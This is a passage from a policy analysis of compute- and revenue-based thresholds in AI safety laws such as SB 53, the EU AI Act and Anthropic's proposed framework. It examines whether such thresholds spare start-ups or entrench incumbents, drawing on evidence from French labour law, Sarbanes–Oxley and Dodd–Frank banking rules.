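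Neither forecast shows that small firms will cross the lines, because one developer can release several large models a year and much of the growth in compute comes from spending. A forecast that Kumar and Manning rely on for most of their growth rate has computing for AI growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.65. The rest comes from making more chips and from leading developers devoting a larger share of them to AI. The forecasts are therefore better evidence that regulators will have more models to supervise than that start-ups will lose their exemption.

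### Hooker's critique and the compute used after pre-training

In the best-known academic attack on compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned in 2024 whether training compute indicates risk at all and warned that the thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised real problems but misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, which are a first filter and don't need to be as accurate as a final judgement of safety. They also expected better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk, which would give regulators time to adjust.

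Their defence of the filter still holds up, but one of their technical recommendations is now outdated. They wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. Since then, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A model that takes 6 × 10^25 operations for each stage is above the American threshold if the law counts both stages, but well below it if the law counts only pre-training. The EU's broader count now looks like the better choice.

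Models are also using more compute after training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, popularised systems that work through a problem at length before answering, which often improves the answer. A training threshold does not count this compute. In Kumar and Manning's figures, training falls from 40% to 30% of AI compute by 2027, with the rest going to experiments and running the models. In another estimate they cite, training's share falls from 90% in 2024 to 70% in 2028. The estimates differ widely on the size of that share, but both show it shrinking, which strengthens Hooker's case that training compute is a poor guide to what a system can do.

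### Letting a regulator move the line

Legislators can respond to these trends by indexing the threshold, which means changing it over time by a rule, a formula or a regulator's decision. Most have left the decision to a regulator. Executive Order 14110 used 10^26 as an interim figure and directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. The EU's AI Act directs the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Kumar and Manning point out that the threshold can be raised or lowered. The Act lists both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but doesn't specify what to do when one supports raising the threshold and the other supports lowering it.

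The Commission had not used this power by July 2025, when its guidelines kept the 10^25 threshold even though the first models above 10^26 were already out. California gives its regulator less freedom. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, from 2027 at the latest, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but only the legislature can change them. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsor in Congress released a revised version in November 2026, so the bill's thresholds may still change before it becomes law.

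The main objection to discretion is that a regulator can be slow, or can listen mostly to the companies with the most lobbyists. Discretion also creates uncertainty, because a start-up planning a large training run cannot be sure where the line will be when the run finishes. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academics and civil society, and that courts and procedural rules limit the agency's discretion. Those safeguards would make abuse harder, but they would also slow down changes to the line.

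### Tying the line to prices or to the frontier

A formula is more predictable. The simplest adjusts a dollar threshold for inflation, as Anthropic's framework does with its $500 million revenue figure. At 3% inflation, the figure would reach about $580 million after five years. The adjustment keeps the threshold from covering smaller firms just because prices have risen, but consumer prices have little to do with how fast AI companies grow or how dangerous their models are.

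A threshold on the cost of training adjusts automatically as hardware gets cheaper. At the prices used earlier, SB 1047's $100 million would buy about 7 × 10^25 operations today and about 2.7 × 10^26 in five years. Reaching the threshold therefore takes more compute over time, but it stays equally hard for a small firm. As the threshold rises in compute and the amount needed for a dangerous model shrinks, the gap between them steadily widens.

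A relative threshold rises with the size of the largest training run. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator would identify the largest existing model and, for the next three months, cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Their forecast suggests that this would keep the regulator's workload roughly constant.

The drawback is that the line rises whether or not the models below it are safe. Suppose the largest model takes 10^27 operations to train, the line is at 10^26, and both grow fourfold a year. After about 20 months the line reaches 10^27, so a new model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations is exempt. But if algorithms have improved threefold a year, that model is more capable than the 10^27 model that was the most advanced in the world 20 months earlier. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale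 or from its position relative to the frontier. If the risk is that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, absolute capability seems to matter more, unless defences have improved as quickly as the models.

A relative threshold also depends on one company's decisions. If the leader trains a model 20 times larger than anyone else's, all its rivals drop below the line at once. The regulator would need to know the size of the leader's training run, which developers often keep secret.

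### Measuring capability instead

Another formula would adjust for better algorithms by using effective compute, the amount of compute that would have been needed with older methods. If methods have become three times as efficient, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations counts as 1.2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler consider this a better indicator of risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from none to 50-fold a year, so a developer and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether a model exceeds the threshold.

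A capability threshold avoids that calculation because it is based on what the model can do. It does not need updating each time algorithms improve, and it would cover a dangerous model however little compute went into it. But somebody has to test a model to learn whether it crosses the threshold, and testing every model would bring back the fixed cost for small firms. If only developers above a compute line must run the tests, the law again misses capable models trained with little compute.

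Heim and Koessler, who want to use compute as the first filter, would accept that gap for now. A regulator could narrow it by screening smaller models with a few inexpensive tests and reserving full evaluations for those with worrying results. If the government paid for the screening, a start-up would avoid most of the expense, though it might still have to delay a release while waiting for the results.

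## Whether thresholds protect the companies above them

Premise 4 of the reply is that the rules above the threshold do not protect the companies already there. It concerns a challenger that has raised perhaps a billion dollars from investors and is about to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Critics argue that a threshold only moves the barrier to entry up to the frontier, where it protects the companies that already comply from new competitors.

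### How a line could create a club

A threshold could protect the companies above it in three ways. A challenger may have to build a compliance department just as it becomes a serious rival. Incumbents may help write standards they already meet. And a firm just below the threshold may decide to stay there, which leaves the firms above with less competition.

The security researcher Niels Provos (2026) makes this charge against Anthropic's June framework in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*. He argues that safety becomes a moat when "an incumbent's existing safety apparatus becomes a legal prerequisite for deployment". Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and detailed reports on its models, so a law requiring them adds little to its costs, while a rival has to start from nothing. Provos grants that a start-up can experiment below the threshold, but says a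 well-funded challenger comes under the rules once it is a credible threat. He notes that the framework's $1 billion spending test can apply to a laboratory with no revenue. He also expects the rules to reach more companies over time, because Anthropic has suggested a capability threshold for later.

Provos is right about the spending test, but his argument about prices is weaker. Anthropic charges $10 for every million tokens that a customer sends to its Fable 5 model and $50 for every million that the model produces. For GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, the same amounts cost $1.40 and $4.40. Provos reasons that rules that burden cheap substitutes protect Anthropic's margins. But he concedes that the financial test may not cover GLM. If it doesn't, Anthropic would have to pay for outside evaluation while one of its cheapest competitors would not, so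 the rule would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. His argument then depends on the future capability threshold, and Anthropic has said only that such a threshold may make sense.

The charge that incumbents write the rules has some support. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate, producing "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". In *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature observed that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. The law made such a framework compulsory for large developers, so the leading companies had done much of the work before it passed.

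How much a standard helps the companies above the threshold depends on how specific it is. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but lets each developer choose its own approach. The frameworks are public, so a newcomer can also borrow from its rivals' frameworks. A law that prescribed one company's testing methods would give that company a much larger advantage.

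### Amodei's reply

In August 2026 Amodei answered the general charge on X, in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He called it a false choice that society must either concentrate AI in a few companies through regulation or distribute it widely. Whether a rule concentrates power depends on what the rule requires. He thinks people in Silicon Valley underrate how far fair institutions can spread power, and compared such institutions to courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

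Amodei said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He gave three examples:

- SB 53 and SB 1047 exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost.
- The testing that Anthropic has urged on the federal government would be more rigorous for frontier models than for models behind them.
- "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter from AI company employees, would, in the version Anthropic prefers, slow the very best models without constraining those that are catching up.

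He argued that such measures hurt the business interests of the leading laboratories and help challengers, including developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

His last argument was that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, mainly because more compute produces better models. Open-weight models help somewhat, but he thinks they shift power towards whoever has the most compute, roughly the same frontier laboratories and perhaps the chip companies. Good rules could therefore make AI less dangerous, constrain the leading companies and still leave room for open-weight models.

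The market figures fit his account of concentration. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic make up most of the frontier market, and that every other dedicated model developer had annualised revenue below $1 billion in late 2025. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so it cannot explain their lead, though a rule can still add to existing concentration.

His claim about stricter tests at the frontier is a better answer to Provos, but graded rules help a challenger only while it is behind the leaders. Once it catches up, it faces the same tests, and Anthropic itself proposes that regulators hold covered models of equal capability to the same standards.

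### What SB 53 requires below its revenue line

SB 53 places some duties on companies below its revenue line if they are above its compute line, so Amodei was not quite right to say that the two California bills "completely exempt" companies below their revenue or cost lines. Such a company must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must notify the state of serious incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and it must inform those staff of their rights.

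The error makes little difference to competition. Developers can include the required facts in the documentation they publish with a model anyway. The law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, although employees of smaller ones can still sue over retaliation. The heavier duties depend on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in June has until January to prepare.

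Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, reports that start-ups say revenue exemptions do not free them from higher compliance burdens. He does not describe those burdens or estimate their cost, so the objection is hard to assess.

### Compliance costs compared with training costs

Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argues in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not comply. He does not mention the exemptions, which would apply to nearly any company of that size. Premise 4 depends on whether the cost would deter a company too large to be exempt.

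Banking offers a benchmark for that cost. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, estimated that the size-based rules of the Dodd–Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, cost a bank with $50 billion in assets about $4.16 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers. The $5 million imagined in the first section is therefore a plausible cost for an AI law with serious duties, and $20 million allows for expensive outside evaluation and security. The table compares both figures with the cost of one final training run at the prices used earlier. It also includes Rinehart's estimate of $33,500 for a law that requires only reporting.

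| Training run | Cost of final run | Reporting only ($33,500) | $5 million a year | $20 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | 0.2% | 36% | 143% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | 0.02% | 3.6% | 14% |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | 0.002% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Suppose investors ignore any cost below 5% of the cost of the final training run. They would then ignore a $5 million cost once the run exceeds about 7 × 10^25 operations, and a $20 million cost above about 3 × 10^26. These figures are probably too high, because the final run is only part of the cost of developing a model. If it were a tenth of the total, as in Appenzeller and Perault's highest estimate, $5 million would be under 4% of the development cost even at 10^25 operations.

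A law with a threshold of 10^25 and no financial test could therefore discourage some entrants, which supports Sacks's objection to that number. But under Anthropic's financial test, a company that only just qualifies on revenue would pay 1% of its AI revenue under the $5 million rule and 4% under the $20 million rule. One that only just qualifies on spending would pay 0.5% or 2% of its research budget.

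The incumbents would pay far less relative to their size. Anthropic told investors that it expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to R&D World. At that rate, $20 million is less than 0.05% of a year's revenue. For a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue, the share is almost 90 times as large. This fits the usual definition of a regulatory moat, but the barrier is small, because a challenger that can raise $1.4 billion for a training run is unlikely to give up because of a $20 million cost.

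### When the rule imposes a delay

A developer loses more by waiting for approval when the market moves fast, while the cost of filing a report barely changes. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and wrote that they should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. Under one of the options in the framework Anthropic published with the essay, an agency could ask a court to fine a developer, to forbid new releases until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, to restrict a model already in use. This is milder than a licence because a developer that has completed its tests does not have to wait for permission, though the tests still take time.

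A delay can cost much more than the paperwork. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, a 60-day wait would cost it about $720 million in sales at the second-quarter rate, or 36 times the $20 million bill. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year and has no older model to sell would use up about $164 million, or about a sixth of its yearly budget, during the same wait. Some of that money would still pay for useful work, since its researchers could carry on.

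A delay's effect on competition depends on who has to wait. Suppose a challenger is 90 days behind the leader. If both wait 60 days, the gap stays the same. If only the leader waits 60 days, as Amodei's graded tests might require, the gap shrinks to 30 days. But if the leader knows the process and waits 60 days while the challenger needs 120, the gap grows to 150 days. A club of incumbents is most likely to form in that last case. Once both companies are covered, moving the threshold would not prevent this, and a deadline for the evaluators would help more.

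### Evidence from French labour law

Size thresholds are much older in other fields, and economists have studied how firms respond to them. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to create a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on the whole population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had more firms just below 50 employees than this pattern would predict, and fewer just above.

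They calculated from the size of this distortion that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Small firms were the main winners, because they paid lower wages and escaped the rules. Workers lost the most, and large firms also lost.

The firms above the French threshold were worse off, which seems to contradict the club argument, but most of their cost rose with the number of employees. In the same economic model, a purely fixed cost makes the firms above the threshold larger, because wages fall and the cost does not grow with each worker they hire. A larger share of the cost of AI safety rules is probably fixed, so the French result is weak evidence that AI thresholds would not protect the companies above them.

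There is also evidence that firms just below a threshold innovate less. ITIF (2021) summarises a study of more than 150,000 French firms by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, who measured innovation by patent applications. Firms usually innovated more when their markets grew, but the increase was smaller for firms with just under 50 employees. If an AI company just below a threshold responded similarly, the leading companies would face somewhat less competition.

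### Evidence from American securities law

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on financial reporting. Its Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls and an outside auditor to report on them. Regulators repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies whose shares held by outside investors were worth less than $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compared these companies with slightly larger ones, before the law and after the first postponement.

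The exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to remain below $75 million. They paid more cash to shareholders and disclosed more bad news in the quarter when regulators measured their size. Those closest to the threshold reduced investment by 3.3% of their assets relative to smaller exempt companies. The study covers only 2003 to 2005, when many managers hoped the postponement would become permanent, so the effect may have faded later.

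The cost they were avoiding was substantial. Among companies that filed the new reports in 2004, median audit fees were 1.14% of revenue for the smallest and 0.13% for the largest, according to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* Part of the problem was that small companies had to compete with large ones for scarce auditors. AI could have the same problem because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a mature independent evaluation industry does not yet exist. Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, which would help challengers if it increased the supply.

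AI companies have less reason to stay small. Suppose a developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, and compliance costs it $5 million once its revenue passes $500 million. An extra $25 million of revenue covers that cost, so only a company that expects revenue between $500 million and $525 million gains by staying below the threshold. If compliance costs $20 million, the range extends to $600 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year would grow from $500 million to $600 million in about three months.

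A compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, 1% below the American threshold, and lose almost nothing in performance. This would weaken the safety law more than it would weaken competition, because the model would still compete with models above the threshold.

### Evidence from banking

The Dodd–Frank Act imposed stricter rules on banks at $10 billion in assets and again at $50 billion. Alvero and colleagues found an unusual number of banks just below each line, but not below other round numbers such as $20 billion, and not before the Act. They estimated from the size of these clusters that banks would pay 0.41% of annual profits to avoid the rules at $10 billion and another 0.11% to avoid those at $50 billion. Banks' own estimates of the cost were usually much higher, which is a reason to be cautious about what AI companies say compliance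 will cost.

Their simulation is the closest thing here to evidence that thresholds protect the companies above them. In it, banks above $50 billion gained market share despite facing the strictest rules, while medium-sized banks stayed smaller to avoid regulation and fewer small banks entered. These are the model's predictions, not changes that the researchers observed and traced to the law. But Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, also found that banks just below the thresholds grew more slowly and charged businesses higher interest rates.

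In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for systemically important banks from $50 billion to $250 billion. Alvero and colleagues found that the clusters of banks below the old thresholds shrank significantly. Regulators added new tiers in 2019, and the Cleveland Fed (2026) found banks clustering just below two of the new thresholds, at $100 billion and $250 billion. Several banks still grew past them. This suggests that thresholds influence growth but rarely stop a bank that has good reasons to expand.

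Some banks cross a threshold by merging. Advisor Perspectives (2025) describes how BB&T and SunTrust combined to form Truist, with more than $500 billion in assets, while M&T, Fifth Third and Citizens stayed below $250 billion for several years. An AI challenger might sell itself to a company that already has a compliance department, which would remove a competitor. Given the costs in the table, though, compliance would be a minor reason to sell compared with the price of chips.

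These are only anecdotes. Researchers at the New York Fed reported in Liberty Street Economics (2016) that too few banks were near the higher thresholds to provide systematic evidence either way. It would be just as difficult to study whether AI developers limit their training compute to stay below a threshold. Kumar and Manning expect only about two dozen models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2026, probably from far fewer companies. Developers also often keep their training compute secret, so researchers might not be able to identify a model trained with compute just below the threshold.
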